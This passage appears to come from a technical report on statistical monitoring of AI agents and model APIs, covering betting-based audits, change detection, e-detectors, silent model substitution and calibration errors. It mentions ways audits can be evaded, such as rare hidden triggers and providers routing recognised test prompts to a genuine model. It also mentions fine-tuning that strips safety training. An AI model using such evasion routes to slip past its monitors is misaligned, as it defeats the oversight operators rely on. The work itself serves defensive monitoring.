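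Suppose the approved version breaks the rule on 2% of prompts and the current one on 6%, independently of each other. The current version alone then breaks the rule on 5.9% of prompts, and the approved version alone on 1.9%. The best bet is $\lambda = 0.52$, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ the alarm comes after about 280 prompts, each requiring two runs. A bettor who knew the normal rate needed only 112 prompts, with one run each. The comparison takes fewer prompts if the two versions fail on the same ones. If the current version breaks the rule wherever the approved one does, and on another 4% of prompts as well, about 125 prompts can be enough.

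Sharing prompts between the versions does not endanger the guarantee. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that their two-sample test remains valid for outputs with a common source, provided that swapping the two outputs in a pair makes no statistical difference when the null hypothesis is true. Their test also covers changes that an average would hide. It replaces $Y_t - X_t$ with $g_t(X_t) - g_t(Y_t)$, where $g_t$ is a function learned from earlier pairs to separate the two versions as well as possible. In many cases the expected number of pairs is at most of the order

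$$\frac{\sigma^2 \log(1/(\alpha\Delta))}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest average difference that any permitted function can find and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of such a difference.

### The behavioural shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (preprint 2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025). They intend the test for companies that keep fine-tuning their own model, and for regulators that certified a model and can afterwards reach it only through an API, the interface through which customers send requests. Their test extends the one in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023), which uses a neural network to choose the bets.

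The audit repeats five steps:

1. Send the same new prompt to the approved model and the current model.
2. Score both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the scores $b_t$ and $b'_t$.
3. Feed both scores to a small network $\phi_{t-1}$, trained only on earlier prompts, and compute the factor
$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$
4. Multiply the wealth by $S_t$, and stop with an alarm if it has reached $1/\alpha$.
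5. Otherwise add the new scores to the training data, retrain the network and continue.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero in the strict version of the audit. The network's output must stay between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q$ below one half, so the factor cannot be negative. The network is trained to make the bets that would have made the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on the earlier scores. For example, suppose the network has learned that the current model gives more toxic answers, and it assigns 0.2 to harmless scores and $-0.2$ to toxic ones. With $\epsilon = 0$, a harmless answer from the approved model and a toxic one from the current model multiply the wealth by 1.4, while the reverse multiplies it by 0.6.

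The network can also process prompts in batches, multiplying the factors within each batch. It must compute its bets for the whole batch before it trains on any of it.

### How the tolerance works

Almost every update changes a model slightly, so a strict test with enough data will eventually reject almost every update. With a tolerance above zero, the null hypothesis allows the two score distributions $P$ and $P'$ to differ by up to $\epsilon$. Richter and colleagues measure the difference by

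$$D(P,P') = \sup_{\phi}\ E[\phi(b) - \phi(b')],$$

the largest average gap that any network of the permitted kind could find between the two models' scores. Under this definition, a difference that no such network can detect counts as zero.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from one line. Once the earlier data are known, $\phi_{t-1}$ is a fixed function, and its average gap cannot exceed $D$. If $D \le \epsilon$, then

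$$E[S_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \ \le\ \frac{1 + D(P,P')}{e^{\epsilon}} \ \le\ \frac{1+\epsilon}{e^{\epsilon}} \ \le\ 1.$$

The wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$. In the published proof, Richter and colleagues wrongly assume that the wealth so far and the next factor are independent, although the network learned its next bet from the same scores that produced the wealth. The result still holds because the proof requires only the conditional expectation above.

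There is a more serious gap in their argument that the best bet makes the wealth grow whenever the distance exceeds $\epsilon$. Dividing by $e^\epsilon$ subtracts $\epsilon$ from the log wealth at every prompt, and the best bet often adds less than that. Take the two versions with independent breach rates of 2% and 6%. For yes-or-no scores and $q$ close to one half, the distance is almost exactly the difference between the rates, 0.04, and the best bet adds 0.0108 per prompt to the log wealth. With a tolerance of 0.02, the wealth therefore shrinks by about 0.9% per prompt, and the audit will probably never detect a rise twice as large as the one it tolerates. The wealth would grow only if the current rate exceeded about 8%. The theorem for the practical test still holds because it assumes that the network achieves enough growth, but it does not cover these changes.

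For yes-or-no scores, the bets from the previous section avoid the problem. The factor $1 + \lambda(Y_t - X_t - \epsilon)$ also has an expected value of at most one if the rate has risen by no more than $\epsilon$. The tolerance lowers this factor by $\lambda\epsilon$, which shrinks with the size of the bet $\lambda$, so for any rise above $\epsilon$ a small enough bet makes money over time. In the example, this test would detect the rise to 6% after about 1,100 prompts at $\alpha = 0.05$.

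### Experiments on toxicity and translation

For the strict test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained models, Llama 3 (8B), Gemma 1.1 (7B) and Mistral (7B), on 50,000 unsafe answers each to remove the safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each model along the way. Perspective API, a classifier for toxic text, scored the models' answers. The researchers tested every checkpoint against its original 48 times at $\alpha = 0.05$, with up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100. Even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of the runs, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further away.

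The false-alarm test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. It used 24 runs per model, each of up to 4,000 prompts in batches of 25. The audit raised a false alarm in one run for Llama (4.2%) and in none for Gemma or Mistral. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test of whether two samples have the same distribution, was repeated after every batch and raised false alarms in two runs each for Llama and Gemma (8.3%) and in none for Mistral. These counts are too small to show much about how the two methods compare. A larger set of runs compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself. Nine had no false alarms and one had a rate of 8%, or about two alarms in all 240 runs.

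The tolerance $\epsilon$ is hard to choose because the distance depends on the network and on the bound $q$, so a value such as 0.01 has no meaning by itself. Richter and colleagues set it by measuring a difference they were willing to accept. They compared Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7, and estimated a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in all 24 runs. The most toxic of the five, which had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model that others had deliberately trained to refuse less.

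Detections became rarer as $\epsilon$ increased towards a model's estimated distance. For one model, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at two settings where $\epsilon$ was above the estimate. Even if the estimate were perfect, the chance of three or more false alarms would be up to 12%, so this is weak evidence of a fault. But the estimates were unreliable. For two of the altered checkpoints, they kept rising until the network had seen the entire dataset.

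In the translation study, the tolerance, or accepted difference, was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 (8B), the examples raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 0.168 to 0.177 and gave a tolerance of 0.0072. The audit compared Llama without examples to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and found a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. The same method failed to detect a difference between two larger models. Examples raised the score of Llama 3 (70B) from 0.079 to 0.121 and gave a tolerance of 0.0604, more than eight times as high. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, over 50% better than Llama 3 (70B) without examples, but none of ten runs with up to 600 prompts raised an alarm. An operator who sets the tolerance this way should first check how large a change it would leave undetected.

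### Updates that are meant to change something

A single tolerance for all behaviour does not suit an update meant to change only some of it. If a company retrains its agent to follow a new refund policy, the agent should answer refund questions differently and everything else as before. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ask the developer to declare the region of intended change before training and to publish a cryptographic hash of the declaration, so that any later alteration can be detected. The operator then runs both versions on ordinary traffic and counts changed decisions outside the region, which Usama and Qadir call leakage.

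They also reverse the null hypothesis, which is now that leakage exceeds a limit such as 5%. Rejecting it certifies the update. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas in the audit of Richter and colleagues a lack of data favours the update. At $\alpha = 0.05$, even an update with no leakage needs at least 59 prompts to be certified, because an update with 5% leakage has a 5.1% chance of passing 58 prompts without a changed decision.

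When Usama and Qadir used a common lightweight method to fine-tune models for a subject or a policy, only 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its region, although accuracy there improved by 1.1 points. Updates could qualify for the 5% certificate on multiple-choice questions if the model was also trained to keep its old decisions on other prompts. This training took a few hundred to a few thousand prompts and no human labels.

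The operator needs human labels to find out whether the new version is better. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, notes that two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers, so only those inputs need labels. If the versions disagree on fewer inputs than the tolerance allows, the update can pass the test without any labels, as 56% of the harmless updates did in his experiments. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a language model as a judge to choose which prompts a human should label, and their betting tests determine whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance.

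Their work also shows that labelling few of the prompts on which the judge is confident can increase the number of labels the test needs. The test must give each rarely chosen label a large weight to keep the estimate unbiased, so one surprising label could take all the bettor's wealth. To prevent this, the bettor has to keep every bet small, even if no surprising label ever appears. A common labelling rule that ignores this problem needed more labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead label each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

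### Silent changes behind a model API

Many agents run on a model that their operator reaches only through an API, so the provider can change it without notice. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Partial faults like this are hard to detect because most answers still come from the unaltered system. If only 16% of answers are affected, the distance $\Delta$ between the reference and current answer distributions is 16% of what it would be if all of them were, and a test whose delay grows with $1/\Delta^2$ takes about 39 times as long.

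The delay grows more slowly if the altered system gives some answers that the true model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for such answers by asking for random numbers and strings, in which each model has its own biases. With enough such answers, the number of queries needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of replaced traffic, so detecting a 16% share takes about six times as many queries as detecting full replacement. Their audit fixes the number of queries in advance, so continuous use would require a sequential version.

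*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors continuously. Every few hours, it sends a fixed set of prompts, totalling 800 short requests per check, and compares the answers with a stored baseline. It converts each comparison into a p-value and accumulates the evidence with e-values. In tests with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version or a compressed model at the next check. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

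Leshin and colleagues do not prove a false-alarm limit for this system, and the stored baseline makes one difficult to prove. If the baseline sample happens to be unusual, it will make every later comparison look suspicious, and a betting test that multiplies the evidence from these comparisons will count the same accident many times. A live reference avoids this problem because the agent and the reference both give new answers in every round.

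An operator can run a permanent reference copy of a model whose weights are public, but must depend on the provider to keep the old version of a closed model available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) revisited four commercial models after a year and could repeat the original audit under the same name and by the same route for only one of them, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1.

A reference copy on the operator's own machines may also differ from an honest provider's copy, since hardware and software affect the answers. Zhang and colleagues found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the many legitimate ways of serving a model in the null hypothesis. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services it was tried on and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

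Even a single provider's unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently when the server groups requests differently. Usama and Qadir found that this alone changed the substance of 11–21% of responses in open-ended chat, so none of their updates could be certified there. Richter and colleagues' audit handles this noise better because it compares distributions of scores, which can be the same even when two copies respond differently to many individual prompts.

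### What a comparison can miss

Like any monitor, the audit can detect a change only if the change affects the scores, and Richter and colleagues consider how to score behaviours such as deception an open problem. Random errors in the score matter less. When they added noise to the toxicity scores, the audit took longer to detect changes but eventually reached the same detection rates. The network can also take several scores at once, though setting a separate tolerance for each behaviour requires separate tests that share $\alpha$.

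The test's result also depends on the choice of prompts. If a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 2,000 typical prompts has an 82% chance of containing no prompt that activates it. A dishonest provider could also recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. For this reason *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

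When agents act through tools, letting both versions handle the same live request might give a customer two refunds. The reference therefore has to use simulated tools, and the current version should too, so that the comparison is fair. The two versions will also have different histories after the first few steps, so the natural observation is a score for a complete run, which takes longer and costs more to obtain than a score for a single answer.

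The audit is designed to compare two fixed versions. If the current version changes only at prompt 3,001, the false-alarm limit still holds for the period before the change, but the network has by then trained on 3,000 pairs from identical versions and may have lost much of its betting money on them. An alarm would show that the versions have differed at some point, but not when the difference began.

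## Changes that come after long normal operation

An agent may behave normally for weeks before anything changes, and a betting test that started on the first day is then slow to react. Take the ticket from the running example, which pays 3 units at a breach and about 0.959 units otherwise. While the breach rate stays at exactly 2%, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

$$0.02 \log 3 + 0.98 \log\frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx -0.0189$$

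per action. After 10,000 normal actions it stands near −189, so the bettor has about $10^{-82}$ units left. If the breach rate then rises to 6%, the log wealth climbs by 0.0267 per action, but it must first make up the 189 and then cover the 6.9 to the threshold of 1,000. That takes about 7,300 actions, whereas a bettor with a full unit needs 258. Each normal action before the change adds about 0.7 actions to the delay.

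Plug-in bets have a milder form of the problem. A bettor who estimates the breach rate from all earlier actions bets almost nothing while the rate is 2%, and so loses little. But after 10,000 normal actions, the estimate changes slowly. If the breach rate then rises to 6%, the overall observed rate is still below 2.4% after another 1,000 actions, and the bets are still far too small. Even if this bettor had lost nothing before the change, the alarm would come about 1,450 actions after it.

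Each time the bettor gets a new unit of money because the old one has run low, a new test begins with its own risk of a false alarm. The money for later starts must therefore either come out of the original unit or be counted in the guarantee.

### Setting money aside for later starts

Suppose the bettor divides the original unit into infinitely many accounts. Account $j$ receives the amount $w_j$, and the amounts add up to one. The bettor leaves account $j$ untouched until action $j$ and from then on bets all of it on every action. If $L_i$ is the payoff of the ticket at action $i$, the total wealth after $t$ actions is

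$$M_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j \prod_{i=j}^{t} L_i \ +\ \sum_{j>t} w_j.$$

The total starts at one and is never negative. Under the null hypothesis, no open account is expected to grow at the next action, and unopened accounts do not change, so $E[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le M_{t-1}$. The total is therefore a test supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ on an unchanged agent is at most $\alpha$. The same bound holds if each account follows a general e-process, because a weighted average of e-processes has an expected value of at most one at every stopping time.

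A convenient choice is $w_j = 1/(j(j+1))$. These weights equal $1/j - 1/(j+1)$, so they add up to one. If the breach rate rises after action 10,000, the account that opens next has lost nothing, but it contains only a hundred-millionth of a unit. Its logarithm must climb by 18.4 to make up for the small start and by another 6.9 to reach the threshold, which takes about 950 actions. If the change comes after $\nu$ normal actions, the delay is roughly

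$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha) + \log(1/w_{\nu+1})}{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)},$$

and with these weights the second logarithm is about $2\log\nu$. A normal period ten times as long therefore adds only 172 actions.

The monitor can track the total money in all open accounts, $A_t$, instead of storing thousands of accounts separately. It updates this total using $A_t = L_t\,(A_{t-1} + w_t)$. The unopened accounts together contain $1/(t+1)$.

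Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the delay in detecting late changes. With $w_j = 1/(1+\log j) - 1/(1+\log(j+1))$, the delay is about 780 actions for a change after action 10,000 and 980 for one after action 1,000,000, compared with 950 and 1,290 for the simpler weights. Under any weights, however, the delay grows as the change comes later. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, the probabilities of raising it in each successive period of 1,000 actions must add up to at most $\alpha$. These probabilities must therefore shrink towards zero, so the test needs more evidence to raise an alarm in later periods.

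Other methods with this guarantee also detect changes more slowly the longer the stream has run. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2020) compares the averages before and after every possible time of change, with a threshold that rises slowly over time. For a shift of size $\kappa$ in observations with noise level $\sigma$, the delay after $\nu$ normal observations is of the order $(\sigma^2/\kappa^2)\log(\nu/\alpha)$. *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) also uses a threshold that rises with the logarithm of time, for monitoring that will end at a date not given to the detector.

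### E-detectors and new money at every action

The alternative is to give the bettor a new unit before every action and count all this money in the guarantee. The total in all accounts then follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts introduced in the 1960s:

$$M_t = L_t\,(1 + M_{t-1}), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The CUSUM procedure, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954, follows only the richest account:

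$$C_t = L_t \max(1, C_{t-1}), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

Neither the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic nor CUSUM can fall towards zero during a long normal period. If the agent takes two normal actions and then breaks the rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic goes from 0.96 to 1.88 to 8.64. CUSUM goes from 0.96 to 0.96 to 3, because it replaces any account worth less than one unit with a new one.

The bettor has received $t$ units by action $t$, and no bet is expected to make a profit under the null hypothesis. Formally,

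$$E[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le 1 + M_{t-1},$$

so $M_t - t$ is not expected to grow, and at every stopping time $\tau$

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau].$$

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) calls any nonnegative process with this last property an e-detector. CUSUM is also an e-detector, because the largest account never holds more than all the accounts combined.

The guarantee follows in one line. Let $T$ be the first time at which the statistic reaches a threshold $b$. At that moment it is at least $b$, so

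$$b \le E[M_T] \le E[T].$$

If the statistic has a positive probability of never reaching $b$, then $E[T]$ is infinite and the bound still holds. The average run length (ARL), which is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing ever changes, is therefore at least $b$.

For an average run length of one million actions, the operator sets $b = 1{,}000{,}000$. When the breach rate rises to 6%, the account opened at the change must grow from one unit to a million. This takes about $13.8/0.0267 \approx 517$ actions, whether the change comes on the first day or after a year. The table compares this delay with those of the two tests that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, both at $\alpha = 0.001$.

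| Normal actions before the change | Single test from the start | Weighted restarts, $w_j = 1/(j(j+1))$ | Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 284 | 517 |
| 1,000 | 960 | 775 | 517 |
| 10,000 | 7,300 | 950 | 517 |
| 100,000 | 71,000 | 1,120 | 517 |
| 1,000,000 | 706,000 | 1,290 | 517 |

The figure of 517 excludes the money in all other accounts. After a long normal period, these hold at least 23.5 units in total, even if the agent has never broken the rule, and more accounts open after the change. Together they bring the average delay below 400 actions. The guarantee is also conservative, because a breach usually carries the statistic well past the threshold. At a normal rate of exactly 2%, the true average run length is about 1.4 million actions.

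At the same threshold, CUSUM never raises the alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does. However, CUSUM's true average run length is much longer than the bound, about 75 million actions in this example if breaches occur independently. If the operator lowered its threshold to about 13,000, CUSUM would still have an average run length of one million actions and would detect the change after roughly 355. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, an exactly tuned CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its run length. Gary Lorden showed this in 1971 for very long run lengths, and George Moustakides proved it in general in 1986.

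Such tuning requires a calculation that covers every kind of normal behaviour. This is simple for breaches with a constant bet, because breaking the rule less often only lowers the statistic. It may be impossible for graded scores whose distribution is unknown and shifting. In that case, Shin and colleagues consider the desired run length the only reasonable value for the threshold $b$, and they recommend Shiryaev–Roberts because it detects changes faster at that threshold.

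If the new breach rate is unknown, the operator can again use a mixture, running one Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each of several bet sizes and averaging them. The average is also an e-detector, but the maximum generally is not.

Shin and colleagues tried such a mixture on the game scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing. They defined normal performance as an average score difference of at most −1 point per game, assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned. The method needed no model of how scores vary from game to game or season to season.

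### What an average run length promises

An average run length of $1/\alpha$ is a much weaker guarantee than a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$. With a threshold of 1,000, the betting test from the second section has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor with the same threshold raises its first false alarm after about 1,400 actions on average, which is about a day and a half for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

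Raising the threshold only delays the false alarm. At a threshold of one million, 13 breaches in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, whatever came before. If breaches occur independently at a constant rate, however low, an unchanged agent will eventually produce such a run, and milder clusters will usually trigger the alarm much earlier. With weighted restarts, the run needed to trigger the alarm gets longer as the accounts get smaller.

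The probability of a false alarm within a given period depends on how the run length varies around its mean. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for a broad class of detectors, including CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, the run length is approximately exponential when the threshold is high. A mean of one million actions then gives a false-alarm probability of 1% within 10,000 actions, 9.5% within 100,000 and 63% within one million. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) makes the same conversion for patients after a heart attack. A mean run length of 180 measurements gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60, and lowering that chance to 5% requires a mean of about 1,200.

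None of these probabilities follows from the mean alone. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a monitor that tosses a fair coin at the first observation and raises the alarm immediately if it lands heads, or at the seventh observation if it lands tails. Its average run length is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation. Even the repeated significance tests from the first section have a guaranteed minimum average run length. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that a monitor which raises the alarm at the first p-value below $\alpha$ has an average run length of at least $1/(2\alpha) + 1/2$, however the p-values depend on each other. For the evening test with a 3.3% chance of a false alarm, the average is at least 15 days, or 30 if the days are independent.

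E-detectors rule out the coin-tossing monitor. If the operator stops at the alarm or at action $t$, whichever comes first, the defining inequality gives

$$P(T \le t) \le \frac{t}{b},$$

so at a threshold of one million the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 actions is at most 1%, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Ramdas shows that the limit also holds when the end of monitoring depends on the data. For every stopping time $\sigma$,

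$$P(T \le \sigma) \le \frac{E[\sigma]}{b}.$$

An operator may thus watch suspicious streams for longer and drop the quiet ones early.

Ramdas also proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this inequality for all stopping times is the threshold rule of some e-detector. Given such a rule, let $M_t$ be zero before the alarm and $b$ from the alarm on. Then $E[M_\sigma] = b\,P(T \le \sigma) \le E[\sigma]$, so $M_t$ is an e-detector by definition. An operator who wants this protection can therefore consider only e-detectors without excluding any rule that provides it.

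Rules that guarantee only the average run length form a larger class. Ramdas represents them by "weak" e-detectors, for which the inequality must hold only when the statistic itself first crosses a level. Weak e-detectors describe every such rule exactly but are of little help in building one, because the average of two may not be valid. An example is the average of the coin-tossing monitor and its mirror image, which raises the alarm immediately on tails. After the first toss, one statistic is 4 and the other is 0, so the combined statistic is always 2. If it were valid, a threshold of 2 would guarantee an average run length of at least 2, but it always reaches that threshold after one observation.

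Some rules in the larger class do detect certain changes faster. Ramdas considers normally distributed observations whose mean may rise by one standard deviation, and requires an average run length of 100. A control chart that allows a 10% false-alarm probability at the first observation has a 38.9% chance of detecting, at that observation, a change present from the start. No e-detector can exceed 9.2%. To keep the required average run length, the chart must then require stronger evidence for later alarms, and its worst-case average delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a chart with a constant threshold.

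More generally, *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, explains that no detector with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore compared detectors by their average delay at the worst time of change and after the least favourable history.

### A limit on ever raising a false alarm, or on how often

Weighted restarts are preferable when an alarm suspends the agent, cancels its certification or sends a provider back to an older model. These interventions should be rare, and a single mistaken one may do more harm than a few hundred further actions by a changed agent. With weighted restarts, the operator can state the risk of a false alarm as one number that stays the same however long the agent runs. The date of the change is also unknown, and *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* points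 out that limiting the probability of an alarm before the change, for every possible date, amounts to limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The added delay is moderate when the change is large. For a rise to 6% after 10,000 normal actions, the delay in the table is 950 actions instead of 517, which is less than half a day longer. For a rise to 2.5%, with bets designed for it, the same comparison gives about 43,000 actions instead of 23,000, so breaches go undetected for almost three more weeks.

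No agent runs forever, so this guarantee reserves part of $\alpha$ for actions after the agent's retirement. If the operator knows that the agent will take at most $N$ actions, they can divide the original unit equally among those actions. Apart from the unopened accounts, this is the same as running Shiryaev–Roberts with the threshold $N/\alpha$. For a million actions and $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is one billion and the delay is about 775 actions, whenever the change occurs. This delay is shorter than with the weights $1/(j(j+1))$ for all changes after the first 1,000 actions.

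The guarantee also covers only one alarm. If the operator repairs the agent and starts again, the new test needs its own $\alpha$. With monthly updates and a new test at the 0.1% level after each one, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is up to 6%.

In routine review, by contrast, an alarm only leads an employee to read yesterday's logs. A false alarm takes up an hour, after which the monitor starts again, so the operator mainly needs to know how many such hours to plan for. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, interprets the reciprocal of the average run length as the rate of false alarms when the procedure restarts after each one. A company with 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day could set an average run length of one million actions per agent and expect at most one false alarm every ten days. Detection then stays equally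 fast however old the agents are, whereas a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm would make detection slower every month.

The average run length is little help in judging any particular alarm. After three years without an alarm, a false alarm would be unsurprising from a monitor with an average run length of one million actions, so an alarm alone is poor grounds for shutting the agent down. The limit $t/b$ applies only from the start of monitoring. If the statistic is already just below the threshold, a false alarm in the coming week is likely however large $b$ is. With many agents, a finite average run length also conflicts with limiting the false discovery rate.

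An operator can use both guarantees on one stream because they use the same payoffs. A Shiryaev–Roberts alarm could trigger a review, while only the total from weighted restarts can suspend the agent. The review's findings may justify intervening sooner, but that decision has no statistical guarantee.

If the operator knows roughly when changes tend to happen, the threshold can also be lowered over time. Ramdas considers a change that, until it arrives, is equally likely to arrive at each action. A late alarm is then less likely to precede the change, so a lower threshold is enough. If changes arrive after 10,000 actions on average, a threshold of 1,000 falls to about 368 by then, and the probability of an alarm before the change is still at most 0.1%. But this guarantee depends on the assumed timing. If the agent never changes, the threshold keeps falling and no longer limits the probability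 of a false alarm to 0.1%.

### Detecting a change without knowing the normal rate

The detectors above need an upper limit on normal behaviour, such as a breach rate of 2%. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes a detector that needs no such limit. It uses confidence sequences, which are interval estimates that remain valid at all times. At every action, the detector starts a new confidence sequence for the breach rate, based only on observations from that action onward. It raises the alarm as soon as no rate lies in all the intervals. For example, the older sequences may allow rates from 1.5% to 2.6%, while one that began after the change allows only rates above 3%.

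If the rate never changes, an alarm requires at least one sequence to have excluded the true rate. Given everything before its start, each sequence ever does so with probability at most $\alpha$. Let each sequence have the value $1/\alpha$ once it has excluded the true rate and 0 before then. Its expected value is at most one, so the sum of these values over all sequences is an e-detector. At an alarm the sum is at least $1/\alpha$, so the average run length is also at least $1/\alpha$.

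Lorden used the same construction in 1971, but with sequential tests instead of confidence sequences, and assumed a known distribution before the change. Shekhar and Ramdas's version also covers dependent observations and quantities other than a mean, if one can construct a confidence sequence for them. To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm instead, Shekhar and Ramdas give the sequence that starts at action $n$ the error level $6\alpha/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These levels add up to $\alpha$. The delay then usually grows with the logarithm of the time of change, as it does with weighted restarts.

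*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes an earlier method that compares a confidence sequence running forward from the first observation with others running backward from the latest. This method usually requires independent observations, and its guaranteed run length is only about half as long.

The monitor must learn the normal rate before it can notice a departure from it, so early changes are hard to detect. For scores between 0 and 1 whose mean shifts by $\Delta$, Shekhar and Ramdas prove a bound on the delay if the change comes after at least

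$$\frac{64}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{64}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

normal observations. For a rise from 2% to 6% and an average run length of one million, this is about 976,000 actions, almost as long as the run length itself. The constants come from a proof that covers every distribution on that range, and the method can detect changes earlier, but the bound doesn't say how much earlier. If the operator does know that normal rates are at most 2%, the monitor can add this range to the intervals that must overlap. The delay bound then holds for a change at any time.

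The monitor also has to update a growing number of confidence sequences, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts with a fixed bet stores a single number. The monitor assumes that the normal rate is constant. If an agent's rate drifts harmlessly from 1.8% to 2.2% over several months, the old and new intervals will eventually stop overlapping and trigger an alarm, even though both rates are acceptable under a test of the limit "at most 2.5%".

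## When normal behaviour is known only from a sample

The tests above need either a known limit on normal behaviour, such as a breach rate of 2%, or a reference copy that the operator can still query. Many operators have only a calibration set, a sample of normal behaviour collected before monitoring starts. An average from this sample is almost always slightly wrong, and this error can cause a false alarm if the test runs long enough.

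### How a small error becomes a false alarm

Suppose an agent's true breach rate is 2%, and its operator estimates the rate from 1,000 recorded actions. The sample contains 20 breaches on average, but about 15% of such samples contain 15 or fewer. An operator who finds 15 will assume a normal rate $\hat\mu$ of 1.5% and multiply the bettor's wealth by $1+\lambda(X_t-\hat\mu)$ after each action. For an unchanged agent, this factor has the expected value

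$$1+\lambda(0.02-0.015) = 1+0.005\lambda,$$

so every bet on a rise has a small expected profit. The wealth is no longer a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the probability of a false alarm to $\alpha$.

The harm depends on the bets. A plug-in bettor, who learns the bet size from the stream, will settle near $\lambda = 0.34$. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.00077 per action and reaches the threshold of 1,000 after roughly 9,000 actions, so a false alarm is certain sooner or later. A bettor who always prepares for a rise to 6% holds a ticket that pays 4 units at a breach and 0.954 otherwise. This bets too much to profit from such a small edge, so the wealth still tends to shrink, but the limit on the probability of a false alarm rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The wealth raised to the power 0.65 is still a test supermartingale, and it equals about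 89 when the wealth reaches 1,000, so Ville's inequality gives a limit of 1/89.

A larger calibration set only postpones the false alarm. The average of $m$ observations typically misses the true mean by $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one observation. If the error favours the bettor, the best bet adds about $1/(2m)$ to the log wealth per action, and the false alarm comes after about $2m\log(1/\alpha)$ actions, which is proportional to $m$. For $m = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, that is about 13,800 actions.

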